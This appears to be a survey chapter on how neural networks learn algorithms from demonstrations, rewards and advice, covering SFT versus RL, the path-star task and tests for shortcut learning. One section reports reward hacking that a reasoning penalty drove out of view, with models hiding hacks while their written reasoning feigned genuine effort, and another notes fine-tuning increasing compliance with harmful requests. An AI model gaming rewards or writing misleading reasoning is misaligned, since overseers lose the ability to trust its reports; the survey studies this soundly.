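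One task was a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, an 8, a 5 and an ace, the training rule allows 10 + 8 + 5 + 1, but the test rule requires something like (13 − 8) × 5 − 1. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use relative ones such as "left" in the test.

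Chu and colleagues started with a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and trained it further with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. The table shows accuracy under the new rules.

| Task | Before | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, with images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
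| Navigation, in text (single steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images (single steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning was better in every row, but most of the difference arose because fine-tuning made performance worse. The navigation scores also count single steps, and with images, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes under the new rules.

The experiments provide less evidence about teaching an algorithm than the claim suggests. In the card game, the demonstrations listed the cards, their values and a correct equation, but not the search procedure that leads to one. Reinforcement learning allowed up to five attempts at each hand, with feedback after each. In a separate comparison, it improved accuracy under the new rule by about 0.5 points with one attempt and 6 points with ten. Chu and colleagues also tried demonstrations that included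 mistakes and feedback, but fine-tuning on them still reduced accuracy under the new rule. In the navigation task, the reward depended on how every step compared with an expert's route, so it contained a good deal of guidance.

Whether reinforcement learning worked depended on how much initial fine-tuning the model had received. Without any, the model wrote long, unstructured responses from which no answer could be extracted, and every run failed. Reinforcement learning also could not correct a model that had been fine-tuned far too much, which kept using the old rule.

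### Longer training and better demonstrations

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reply in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that the conditions of such experiments explain many of fine-tuning's failures. They trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning, then tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model was better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere, and it did worse on some tests. Chu and colleagues' claim would predict this. But after eight passes, the model had recovered and did better than the original in programming and science as well.

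Repetition helped more than variety when the number of training updates was fixed. Eight passes through 2,500 problems gave a score of 59.9% on a test of graduate-level science, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. After 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate, overtraining lowered scores even in mathematics.

The content of the demonstrations mattered just as much, as the results for the same 14-billion-parameter model show.

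| Demonstrations | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same solutions without the exploratory reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Number game with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

In Countdown, the number game in the last row, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, much as in Chu and colleagues' card game. But the Countdown demonstrations showed the search, including dead ends, backtracking and checks. Practising that search on a simple game improved results in all three subjects. Ren and colleagues did not repeat the card-game experiment with changed rules, so they have not shown that such demonstrations would have prevented the original failure.

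The model's ability mattered too. On the same mathematics data, a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained almost nothing and kept writing very long answers. Ren and colleagues think weaker models copy the length of the reasoning without learning how it works.

Two other papers from 2026 also suggest that the gap depends on the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* proposes filtering the demonstrations to close the gap in models that handle images. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* reports that supervised fine-tuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning when both had the same total budget of rollouts, and better when the demonstrations also came from a mixture of sources.

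Reinforcement learning can still have an advantage when examples are scarce. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 64 programming problems and compared versions that each solved about 60% of them. They then tested these versions on variations increasingly different from the original problems.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuning on reference solutions | Reinforcement learning |
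|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, in C++ instead of Python | 24% | 41% | 54% |
| Same problem with a new story | 29% | 31% | 38% |
| Different problem of the same type | 24% | 19% | 33% |
| Unrelated problem | 22% | 22% | 35% |

With 256 training problems, the advantage on the two most distant tests disappeared. In the original experiment, a model given guidance during reinforcement learning (pseudocode or a statement of the key idea) learned the problems in 60 to 70 steps instead of 170, but did worse on different problems afterwards.

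### What training makes a model forget

In some of the failures above, the model lost skills it already had, such as choosing the right step in the navigation task. Chen and colleagues likewise interpret the errors with negative numbers as forgotten arithmetic.

In the C++ test, most of the damage came from imitating someone else's text, not from fine-tuning itself. After fine-tuning on reference solutions in Python, 17.6% of the model's C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. But when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own correct Python solutions, only 6.8% failed to compile. Solutions from another model were even less likely under the original model than the reference solutions were, and training on them transferred worse.

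This effect may arise because fine-tuning gives extra weight to unlikely text. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that fine-tuning amounts to reinforcement learning that rewards only an exact copy of the demonstration, with a larger reward the less likely the model was to produce it. Fine-tuning therefore strongly reinforces responses the model would hardly ever give, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning mostly reinforces responses it already gives fairly often.

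Good demonstrations can also weaken behaviour unrelated to the task. Training on Ren and colleagues' long mathematical reasoning made all three models they tested more willing to comply with harmful requests. One model gave excuses for answering, such as an "educational" purpose, in 67% of its responses to such requests, up from 6% before training. When the training data had the same problems and final solutions but no exploratory reasoning, the figure was 31%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to persist through obstacles and treated their own refusals as obstacles too.

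When a model already succeeds some of the time, training on its own correct attempts disrupts it least. Traces written by a program may be in a style unfamiliar to the model. Chen and colleagues propose mixing ordinary mathematics into training on these traces so that the model keeps its arithmetic ability, but they have not tested this.

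## Can guidance hide what the agent has learned, and how is that detected?

An agent can earn a good score with a procedure that its teacher did not intend, as the altered UCB formula showed. Demonstrations specify every step, but a network trained on them can still fail to learn the difficult part, because under teacher forcing the correct earlier steps in its input can reveal too much.

### The path-star task

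Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that isolates this problem. It uses a path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length extend from a start point. Prakash and Buvanesh's reward experiments used the same kind of graph. The network reads all the links in random order, then the start and a goal at the end of one arm. It must then write the path from the start to the goal.

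Suppose the arms are S→A→B→C and S→D→E→F, and the goal is F. The right path is S, D, E, F. It is easy to find by working backwards from F, because only one link leads to F and only one leads to E, but the network has to write D first.

During training, the network is given D when it predicts E, so it only has to look up the link that starts at D. It can find F the same way. Neither prediction requires it to know where the arm ends. Only one prediction in each path does, the choice between A and D.

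Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of exactly the same shape. On graphs whose arms had four points each, GPT-2 Large, an older language model, found the right path 48.9% of the time with two arms, 19.4% with five and 10.3% with ten. Picking an arm at random would score 50%, 20% and 10%. A small transformer and Mamba, a network with a different architecture, got similar results. All three had learned to reproduce the training paths for these graphs perfectly.

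To find out what the networks had learned, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as the first point of the path and let them continue. On graphs with up to ten arms, the networks followed the chosen arm to its end at least 96% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

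Averaging the score over individual points would have hidden the failure. With five arms, a network that receives the correct earlier points always gets the last three points right and gets the first one right a fifth of the time. Its average score per point is 80%, although it finds only 20% of the paths.

The small transformer makes its mistake at the first step, so this is not the compounding of errors that Ross and colleagues studied. When it received the correct first point, it completed even arms of about 40 points with very few mistakes. Training on its own rollouts would not solve the problem, because every demonstration already contains the state where it makes the mistake.

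Once the network can look up the later points, they no longer help it learn the first one. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this leaves too little feedback. To choose the first point, the network has to trace the whole arm internally, and if any look-up is wrong, the result is no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each of five look-ups, the network would have 100,000 combinations to try, with no sign of progress until all five were right. A network already biased toward repeating the same operation would have only ten to try, so the difficulty also depends on learning bias.

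They checked this explanation by training GPT-2 Large to predict only the first point, and it still did no better than chance. The first point was therefore hard to learn even without interference from the later points, and teacher forcing had removed the help that the rest of the path could have given.

### Changing the order and the inputs

Two changes to the training made most of these graphs solvable. In one, the network wrote the path backwards, starting from the goal. In the other, called teacherless training, it received placeholder tokens instead of the correct earlier points, so it had to work out the whole path from the graph. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large found the right path.

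| Training | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms | 20 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher forcing | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| Teacherless | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0% |
| Path written backwards | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

In teacherless training, the network learned the later points of the path before the earlier ones, which suggests that it worked backwards from the goal without being told to. This was much harder to learn than the backwards path, which both the small transformer and Mamba learned on graphs with up to ten arms. In teacherless training, the small transformer succeeded only on the easiest graphs, and Mamba never did.

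In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept ordinary teacher forcing but changed the training text. In some examples, they copied a few later points of the path, between special markers, to just before the first choice. The network then had to predict part of the far end of the arm before it could look anything up. On graphs with two, five and twenty arms, accuracy rose from 50%, 20% and 5% to 100%, even when the network wrote the path in the usual way during the test. On graphs with two longer arms, accuracy stayed at 50% when the network wrote the path in the usual way, but reached 91% when it first wrote some later points itself.

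The same change helped when Thankaraj and colleagues trained a language model on traces of a textbook algorithm for finding strongly connected components, which are groups of points that can all reach each other. On graphs of 15 points, inserting later parts of the trace raised accuracy from 27% to 48%.

These results matter to anyone who records demonstrations, because the path in Bachmann and Nagarajan's task gives the answer without the search that produced it. A trace of the search would first show the steps back from F to E and from E to D, and the network could then copy the path in the right order. Bachmann and Nagarajan likewise explain that their result does not contradict the theorems in favour of showing intermediate steps, because those theorems concern steps that come before the answer they help to produce.

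In insertion sort, the current state determines the next action, so a network that learns to predict each step from the one before has learned the algorithm. For addition, whether this holds depends on the order in which the teacher writes the digits. The first digit of 96 + 125 depends on carries from the right, so a network that writes the answer from left to right has to calculate them before it writes anything. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that a small transformer learned three-digit addition from fewer examples when it wrote the digits in reverse. Teacherless training also helped, though slightly less.

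### Is teacher forcing to blame?

Bachmann and Nagarajan took the failure as evidence against using next-token prediction to teach planning. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure with smaller networks and then looked for other causes.

One possible cause is the order in which the input presents the links and the goal. An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so its representation of each link can depend only on what came earlier. When the links are in random order, the network needs different rules for connecting two links, depending on which it reads first. If the goal comes at the end, the network's representations of the links also can't depend on the goal. Frydenlund varied the link order and the goal's position, and trained each version 11 times. The table shows the share of training runs in which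 the network learned the task.

| Order of the links | Position of start and goal | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | After the graph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Before the graph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Each arm kept together | After the graph | 100% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| Each arm kept together | Before the graph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because when each arm stays together, the first point is always the same distance before the goal in the text, and a network can find it by counting positions. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) acknowledges this and uses a better control, in which the links of each arm stay in order but links from other arms come between them. Networks learned this version too, so reading from left to right does account for some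 of the difficulty.

Overfitting is another cause. There are so many possible graphs that the training set almost never contains the same one twice with different goals, so a network can fit the data using accidental patterns in the rest of the graph, without using the goal. In the 2024 experiments, Frydenlund added copies of each graph with a different goal, which showed the network that the goal determined the answer. Ordinary left-to-right networks still never solved the fully shuffled version. But with two such copies and a separate encoder that could process the whole input graph at once, 5 of 11 runs succeeded on graphs with three arms. These runs used teacher forcing, so it does not make the task impossible to learn.

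The 2025 paper also teaches ordinary left-to-right networks to solve shuffled graphs. One method randomly hides some of the correct earlier points during training or replaces them with wrong ones. If D is hidden when the network has to predict E, the network can find E by working back one link from the goal. Predicting D requires working back two links. The training data therefore contains shorter versions of the search, like the short instances that helped reward-trained networks learn chains. Another method trains the network to rank all the remaining points of the path in order, ahead of every point on the other arms.

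Frydenlund concludes that the network fails the task because the task gives it too much help with the easy predictions and no simpler version of the hard one. These methods worked on small graphs and became less reliable as the arms grew longer or more numerous. Their success refutes the claim that next-token prediction can't learn the task, but a teacher who used the original demonstrations and looked only at the accuracy of each prediction would still mistakenly think the network had learned most of the procedure.

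### Sorted lists inside an unfinished sort

In the path-star task, the teacher's help let the network avoid part of the problem. The standard CLRS network can predict the final answer without following the teacher's steps at all, because a separate part of it makes that prediction.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the official version on insertion sort before designing their own network. Over 1,000 training updates, the output error fell quickly, but the error on the intermediate states hardly changed. The official version's predictions of one representative part of the state stayed inaccurate at every step of the algorithm.

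Mylonas and Spyropoulos then looked for the sorted list inside the network. The output decoder normally runs only after the last step. They applied it after every step, without changing anything else, for 64 lists of 16 numbers.

| After step | Lists that the decoder read as sorted | Lists that insertion sort had finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 |
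| 14 | – | 5 |
| 15 | – | 64 |

Insertion sort can't finish this early on a random list. Each step in this version inserts one number, so 16 numbers take 15 steps. The list is in order one step early only if its last number is the largest, which is true of one list in 16, or about four in 64. It is in order two steps early only if the last two numbers are both in place, which is true of one list in 240.

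Half of the lists were therefore available in sorted form after four steps, when insertion sort would have sorted only the first five numbers. This fits the parallel method of comparison described earlier. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call the behaviour "rush-to-output" and regard it as a shortcut.

They also state the experiment's limits. The network does not stop early, and nobody normally uses the output decoder at these steps. A list that decodes as sorted does not show which method sorted it. But the result shows that the network's internal numbers did not simply match the steps of insertion sort, which would not yet have produced the complete order.

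### Two predictions from the same network

A network can train on the steps without using them to produce its answer. The decoders for the states and the output take the same internal numbers as input, but the training objective does not penalise a mismatch between the list in the last predicted state and the list in the output.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared the two decoders in 2023, on insertion sort with 64 numbers. After every step, they measured how many of each decoder's pointers already agreed with the network's own final output. The state decoder's pointers matched it poorly. They suggest that a network could treat the sequence of states as a separate task with no direct connection to the output.

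The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why the more gradual updates that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found in the network trained on the steps seem to conflict with the 2026 result. Mylonas and Spyropoulos counted completely sorted lists of the training length. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova counted individual pointers on longer lists and compared them with the network's own output, which could be wrong. Training on the steps may have made the computation somewhat more sequential without making it follow insertion sort.

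Mylonas and Spyropoulos's discrete executor closes this gap. It has no separate output decoder, so its final list is its last state. If it gets a state wrong, it has to continue from that state.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

The steps a language model writes may not have led to its answer, even though it writes both with the same mechanism and can read the steps before it answers. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) tested this by training models on traces swapped between problems, so that each problem came with its correct answer but another problem's trace.

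Models trained on the swapped traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and often better, especially on problems unlike those in training. Yet the traces they wrote were consistently invalid for the problem they were solving. If they had learned to answer by carrying out the traces, they should have done much worse.

The position paper *Position* (2025) describes maze experiments in which transformers learned to imitate the traces of A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths. A program could check every step they wrote. Even models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. There is little reason to expect further training with rewards to improve the traces, because the usual reward depends only on the final solution.

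A swapped trace contains no information about how to solve the problem next to it, so any benefit must come from something else. *Position* suggests that a consistent pattern in the training text may be enough. Extra tokens also let a transformer do more computation before it answers, regardless of their content. Neither explanation requires the model to carry out the algorithm described in the trace.

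Written steps do affect the answer in some tasks. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' chain task, a one-layer transformer could move along the chain only by writing each point and reading it again. In the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a step moves a pointer or writes a digit, so a wrong step usually makes the sum wrong. But when a model can reach the answer without using what it has written, it can produce valid steps and a correct answer even though the steps did not lead to the answer.

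### Penalising what the model writes

A teacher might respond by training on the written reasoning as well as the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental experiment at Google that shows the danger of doing this. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended) also covered the model's written reasoning.

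Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

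If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end, and undisclosed hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged progress by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement over the same period.

In a comparable run, the trainers removed the reasoning from the penalty's input, and the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. But the comparison involves only two runs, and the affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

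A model's written reasoning can become misleading even when no penalty targets it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with openly available models that learned to hack during reinforcement learning. In runs with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from departing too far from its original behaviour, the models hacked the task while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve it. The penalty may have preserved the style of the original reasoning while the rewards changed what the model did.

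For a teacher who wants faithful execution, these cases are a reason not to treat the text as proof that the model followed the procedure, particularly once training has rewarded or penalised that text. A model can learn to write an acceptable trace the same way the path-star networks learned the easy points.

### What reward-trained agents compute

An agent trained only on rewards has no demonstration to copy, so it may not follow any algorithm its trainer had in mind. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model for a Simple Sorting Task*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained 475 small transformers to sort and then examined how the models sorted.

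Each agent received the numbers from 1 to 6 or from 1 to 8 in some order and could swap any two neighbours. It earned 1 for a move that sorted the list and lost 0.001 for any move that didn't. The networks had a single attention head, which made them relatively easy to inspect. Bhalla and colleagues also varied the embedding dimension, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each item.

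The attention head tended to assign larger values to larger numbers, so it encoded the order of the whole list, although the agent only had to choose one swap. The agent then usually swapped the neighbours whose assigned values differed most. Among accurate agents, about 76% of the chosen swaps had the largest difference, and more than 92% had one of the two largest.

Part of this agreement is unavoidable, because a correct swap must exchange neighbours that are in the wrong order, and a short list has only a few such pairs. If the encoded order were perfect, an agent that chose at random among the correct swaps in a list of six would pick the largest difference about 45% of the time and one of the two largest about 82% of the time. The observed rates are clearly higher, but they do not rule out other influences on the choice. Bhalla and colleagues present the mechanism as a hypothesis about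 how the agents sort.

If the agents follow the largest difference, they perform neither insertion sort nor bubble sort, although the paper describes their moves as bubble-sort-style. On the list 3, 2, 4, 1, both textbook algorithms begin by swapping 3 and 2, while an agent that followed the largest difference would begin by swapping 4 and 1.

Accuracy stopped improving at fairly small embedding dimensions, but the internal order became more consistent up to a dimension of about 30, so the scores would not have shown how well the agents represented the list. At that dimension, agents that sorted six numbers accurately had an average of 87% of pairs in the right order internally, compared with 50% for a random order. Agents that sorted eight numbers accurately reached 78%, and inaccurate ones averaged 57%.

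Large language models can also develop methods that nobody taught them directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated roughly how large the sum was, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its explanation matched what people write about addition, but not the computation the researchers had traced.

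### Six tests

No single test settles whether an agent has learned the intended algorithm. Each can expose a different kind of failure.

| Test | What failure can reveal | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the guidance | The agent depended on something the teacher supplied | It may succeed by another method |
| Let the agent run on its own outputs | Correct earlier steps had concealed its mistakes | The procedure may work only at the training length |
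| Lengthen the inputs | The procedure depends on the training length | Another algorithm may also work at every length |
| Decode the internal states | Expected information is missing, or the answer appears too early | The agent may not use the information |
| Alter an internal state or written step | The answer does not depend on what the experimenter changed | Other steps may have no effect |
| Choose inputs on which algorithms differ | The agent follows a different procedure | A further algorithm may agree on the same inputs |

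The simplest test is to withdraw the guidance, but the test must remove all the help that the agent won't have in use. In the POPE experiments, an instruction raised success when given with a prefix but lowered it without one. Less obvious help can remain in a test. The fixed-state graph network still ran for as many rounds as the reference algorithm, so the test did not show whether it had learned when to stop.

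Running on its own outputs is a demanding test for an agent trained with teacher forcing. Insertion sort takes about 4,200 comparisons on average to sort 128 random numbers. An agent that got 99.9% of these steps right and could not recover from a mistake would sort only about 1.5% of the lists. The discrete executor's perfect score at that length therefore could not have come from the correct states it received in training.

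Longer inputs can expose procedures that rely on a fixed size, as with the network that numbered the layers of a graph and ran out of states. But an agent can also fail on longer inputs for reasons unrelated to its algorithm. Mahdavi and colleagues' depth-first search network failed on small graphs when only the numbering of the points had changed. A network that compares all the numbers in parallel could sort long lists perfectly without performing any step of insertion sort.

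Decoding can show what information a network contains and when it becomes available, but not whether later steps use it. A failure to decode something may also only mean that the decoder was unsuitable. Altering the network's internal state is a stronger test. Suppose a network is sorting 5, 2, 4 and has reached 2, 5, 4. An experimenter replaces its internal state with one from another run that has reached 2, 5, 3. A network that works from its current state should finish with 2, 3, 5. If it still produces 2, 4, 5, it has instead used the original input, which CLRS networks usually receive again at every step.

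The same test works on written steps. An experimenter can change a carried digit in a model's addition and let it continue. If the model copies the error into its answer, the answer depends on that digit. If the answer is still correct, the model may have corrected the error or may never have used the digit. Repeating the test with different digits, and checking whether the model writes a correction, can help distinguish these cases. Bachmann and Nagarajan also used this kind of test. They changed the first point of the path, and the networks would then follow any arm, which showed which rule they were using.

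### Inputs that separate two algorithms

Comparing an agent's steps with a reference is useful only if other plausible algorithms would produce different steps. Insertion sort and bubble sort pass through the same arrangements on every list of three numbers. On 3, 2, 1, for example, both produce 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3 and finally 1, 2, 3. An agent could match insertion sort on all six orders and still have learned bubble sort.

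The list 4, 3, 2, 1 separates them at the third swap.

| Swap | Insertion sort | Bubble sort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| 5 | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

After two swaps, insertion sort keeps moving the 2 left until it is in place, while bubble sort continues to the right and swaps 4 with 1. Both then reach 2, 3, 1, 4, so a test that checked only the later states would miss the difference.

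Longer lists do not always help. The two algorithms produce different arrangements for only six of the 24 orders of four numbers. In these six, the third number is smaller than the first two and the largest number is not at the end. The earlier example, 5, 2, 4, 1, is not one of them, so the experimenter can tell the two algorithms apart on it only by recording the comparisons as well as the list.

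The test input should also be able to reveal procedures that are not in any textbook. Bhalla and colleagues' agents, for example, tended to swap the neighbors with the largest difference. On the list 4, 3, 1, 2, an agent doing this would start by swapping 3 and 1. Insertion sort and bubble sort would both start by swapping 4 and 3, and would first differ at the third swap. This one list can distinguish all three procedures, but even thousands of three-number lists could not distinguish insertion sort from bubble sort by their swaps.

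## How can the least sufficient guidance be measured?

A teacher who knows an algorithm can usually supply far more guidance than a learner needs. The least sufficient guidance is the smallest amount of one kind of guidance that brings a given learner, within a given training budget, to a chosen standard of success with a stated probability q:

$$g^*(q)=\min\{\,g:\Pr(\text{a run with amount } g \text{ meets the standard})\ge q\,\}$$

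The probability covers everything that varies between training runs, such as the network's starting parameters, the order of the data and which examples come with guidance. The minimum amount of guidance can change with the learner, algorithm, budget or standard. More guidance can make results worse, so an experimenter should check that larger amounts also meet the standard.

### The fewest examples that identify a rule

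Goldman and Kearns gave the classical version of this quantity, the teaching dimension, in *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995). The teaching dimension of a class of rules is the minimum number of labelled examples a teacher needs to single out the hardest rule to teach from all the others in the class.

Suppose 1,000 points lie in a row, and the rule gives the label 0 to every point before some threshold and 1 to the rest. If the threshold is point 638, the teacher shows that point 637 has label 0 and point 638 has label 1. No other threshold fits, so two examples are enough. A learner that chooses which points to ask about can halve the remaining range each time, which takes about ten questions. A learner that receives random points must see both 637 and 638, which takes 1,500 draws on average.

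The number of examples needed also depends on which other rules the learner considers possible. If every possible rule gives the label 1 to exactly one of the 1,000 points, a single example is enough to identify the rule. But if the learner also considers the rule that gives no point the label 1, the teacher has to show all 1,000 points to teach that rule.

Teaching dimension understates what a neural network needs because it assumes a learner that knows the class of rules and discards every rule that conflicts with an example. A network can represent many functions that fit the two threshold examples, including one that outputs 1 only for point 638. Its learning bias determines which one it learns, usually over many updates. Similarly, one trace on the list 4, 3, 2, 1 is enough for a learner that expects either insertion sort or bubble sort, but a network could memorise the trace.

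The eight graphs that Nerem and colleagues used to train a network on Bellman-Ford are closer to a minimal teaching set, but only for a network with a very restricted design.

### Why different kinds of guidance have no common scale

Experimenters count demonstrations in traces, advice in actions and prefixes in fractions of a solution. Bits of information are not a suitable common unit, because they do not measure what a learner lacks. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, point out that a mathematical question already determines its answer, so the answer adds no information in the usual information-theoretic sense. The learner may still be unable to compute it. The same is true of an insertion sort trace, which anyone who knows the algorithm can write out from the starting list.

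CoT information avoids this problem by measuring how well the steps separate the true rule from a specified class of alternatives, but nobody can list the alternatives a large network might learn.

The most useful kind of guidance also varies with the task. Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* that advice about actions may help most when the agent has many actions to choose from. Rewards from the teacher may be better when the task itself rarely gives any and the teacher cannot make quick, detailed decisions. They also observe that researchers have mostly shown that a method helps, without showing where or why.

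An experimenter can still compare how much time and effort two kinds of guidance take, but the result depends on the teacher. A sorting program can write a million traces with little computation, while a person soon gets tired. In one simulated football game that Taylor and colleagues cite, three minutes of human demonstrations saved the agent seven hours of learning.

### A few full traces among many partial ones

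For a Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a full trace records the calls to subprograms as well as the basic actions. A recording of someone doing the task shows only the actions. In long addition, for example, the recording shows a pointer moving left and a 1 appearing, but not that both belong to a subprogram for carrying. Li, Tarlow and colleagues (2017) asked in *Neural Program Lattices* how many traces need to include the calls.

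When a trace omits the calls, the number of ways to group its actions into calls grows exponentially with its length. The ideal training objective would add up the probabilities of all groupings that produce the recorded actions. The Neural Program Lattice approximates this sum by keeping one averaged memory for all groupings that have completed the same number of actions and are at the same call depth.

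Fox, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Parametrized Hierarchical Procedures for Neural Programming*, further reduced the number of full traces needed by changing the learner. Each of their procedures is a numbered sequence of steps. The system records which procedures are running and which step each has reached, so the network does not have to learn to. The hidden part of a trace then has few enough possibilities for exact calculation.

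All the learners in the table trained on 16 additions of each length from 1 to 10 digits.

| Learner | Full traces | Traces with actions only | Accuracy at 500 digits | Accuracy at 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Programmer-Interpreter | 160 | 0 | below 100% | below 100% |
| Neural Program Lattice | 10 | 150 | 100% | below 100% |
| Parametrized Hierarchical Procedures | 3 | 157 | 100% | 100% |

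The 157 traces without calls contributed a great deal. They still showed every basic action, and a Neural Programmer-Interpreter trained on ten full traces alone could not add numbers longer than those in training. It would therefore be misleading to say that three full traces are enough to teach addition.

Fox and colleagues also did some searching to get the three-trace result. With fewer than ten full traces, they had to stop training the top-level procedure early, and they got their results by evaluating copies of the network saved at different points in training. They also tried different weights for the full traces, and both showing and hiding the step number when the network decided whether to end a procedure.

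Traces without calls helped only when the full traces alone already gave reasonable results. Otherwise, the traces without calls could lead the network to group actions differently from the teacher, so Fox and colleagues had to use fewer of them or give them less weight. A learner that groups actions differently might still add correctly, so learning to add may require less guidance than learning the intended hierarchy of calls.

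They also tested both designs on a building task, in which the agent places blocks to form a rectangle on a grid. With 64 full traces, their learner succeeded every time and the Neural Programmer-Interpreter 72.4% of the time. With 16 full traces and 48 partial ones, their learner scored 96.9% and the Neural Program Lattice 50.2%. The built-in record of calls probably explains much of the gap, although the training set-ups differed in other ways, such as the number of examples per update.

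### A fixed budget of advice

The value of advice depends on when the learner gets it. In *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), a trained teacher agent advised a new student agent on which action to take, but only a limited number of times. In Pac-Man, where the player collects food in a maze and avoids ghosts, the limit was 1,000 pieces of advice, enough for about half of one well-played game, while students practised for 1,000 games.

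The teacher measured the importance of a state s as

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total reward that will follow action a. If it expects 1,500 more points after the best move and 1,300 after the worst, the importance is 200. Torrey and Taylor compared four rules for spending the budget:

| Rule | When the teacher gives advice |
|---|---|
| Early advice | In every state until the budget runs out |
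| Importance | In states above a chosen level of importance |
| Correcting mistakes | In important states where the student has announced a wrong move |
| Predicting mistakes | In important states where the teacher expects a wrong move |

For students that described the maze with seven detailed features, early advice made no significant difference to the speed of learning. The same amount of advice helped under each of the other three rules, and correcting mistakes helped most. The best teacher that corrected mistakes spread its advice over about 100 games. Students with a simpler policy to learn benefited from all four rules and did best when they received most of the advice in their first ten games.

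These comparisons favour the last three rules somewhat, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten levels of importance for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best one. Correcting mistakes also requires extra communication, since the student has to announce every move in advance. A student that understood this rule could treat the teacher's silence as approval, so counting only the advice given would miss some of the guidance.

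Predicting mistakes worked well in Pac-Man, where the teacher's predictions of the student's moves were usually 80% to 90% accurate. In a simpler task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the predictions were right only about half the time, and in one comparison predicting mistakes worked no better than early advice.

To find the least sufficient advice, an experimenter would fix a target score and a number of practice games, then reduce the advice budget until students missed the target. The limit on practice is essential because a student that can reach the target alone, given enough games, would need no advice if practice were unlimited. Torrey and Taylor expected advice to speed up learning without changing the level that students eventually reached.

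### The shortest prefix that brings a success

The search for prefixes in POPE also measures a minimum by keeping the shortest opening of a solution from which the model succeeds at least once. The result depends partly on luck. If the model succeeds 5% of the time from a given prefix, eight attempts have a 34% chance of including a success and 64 attempts have a 96% chance. A search with more attempts therefore tends to find shorter prefixes.

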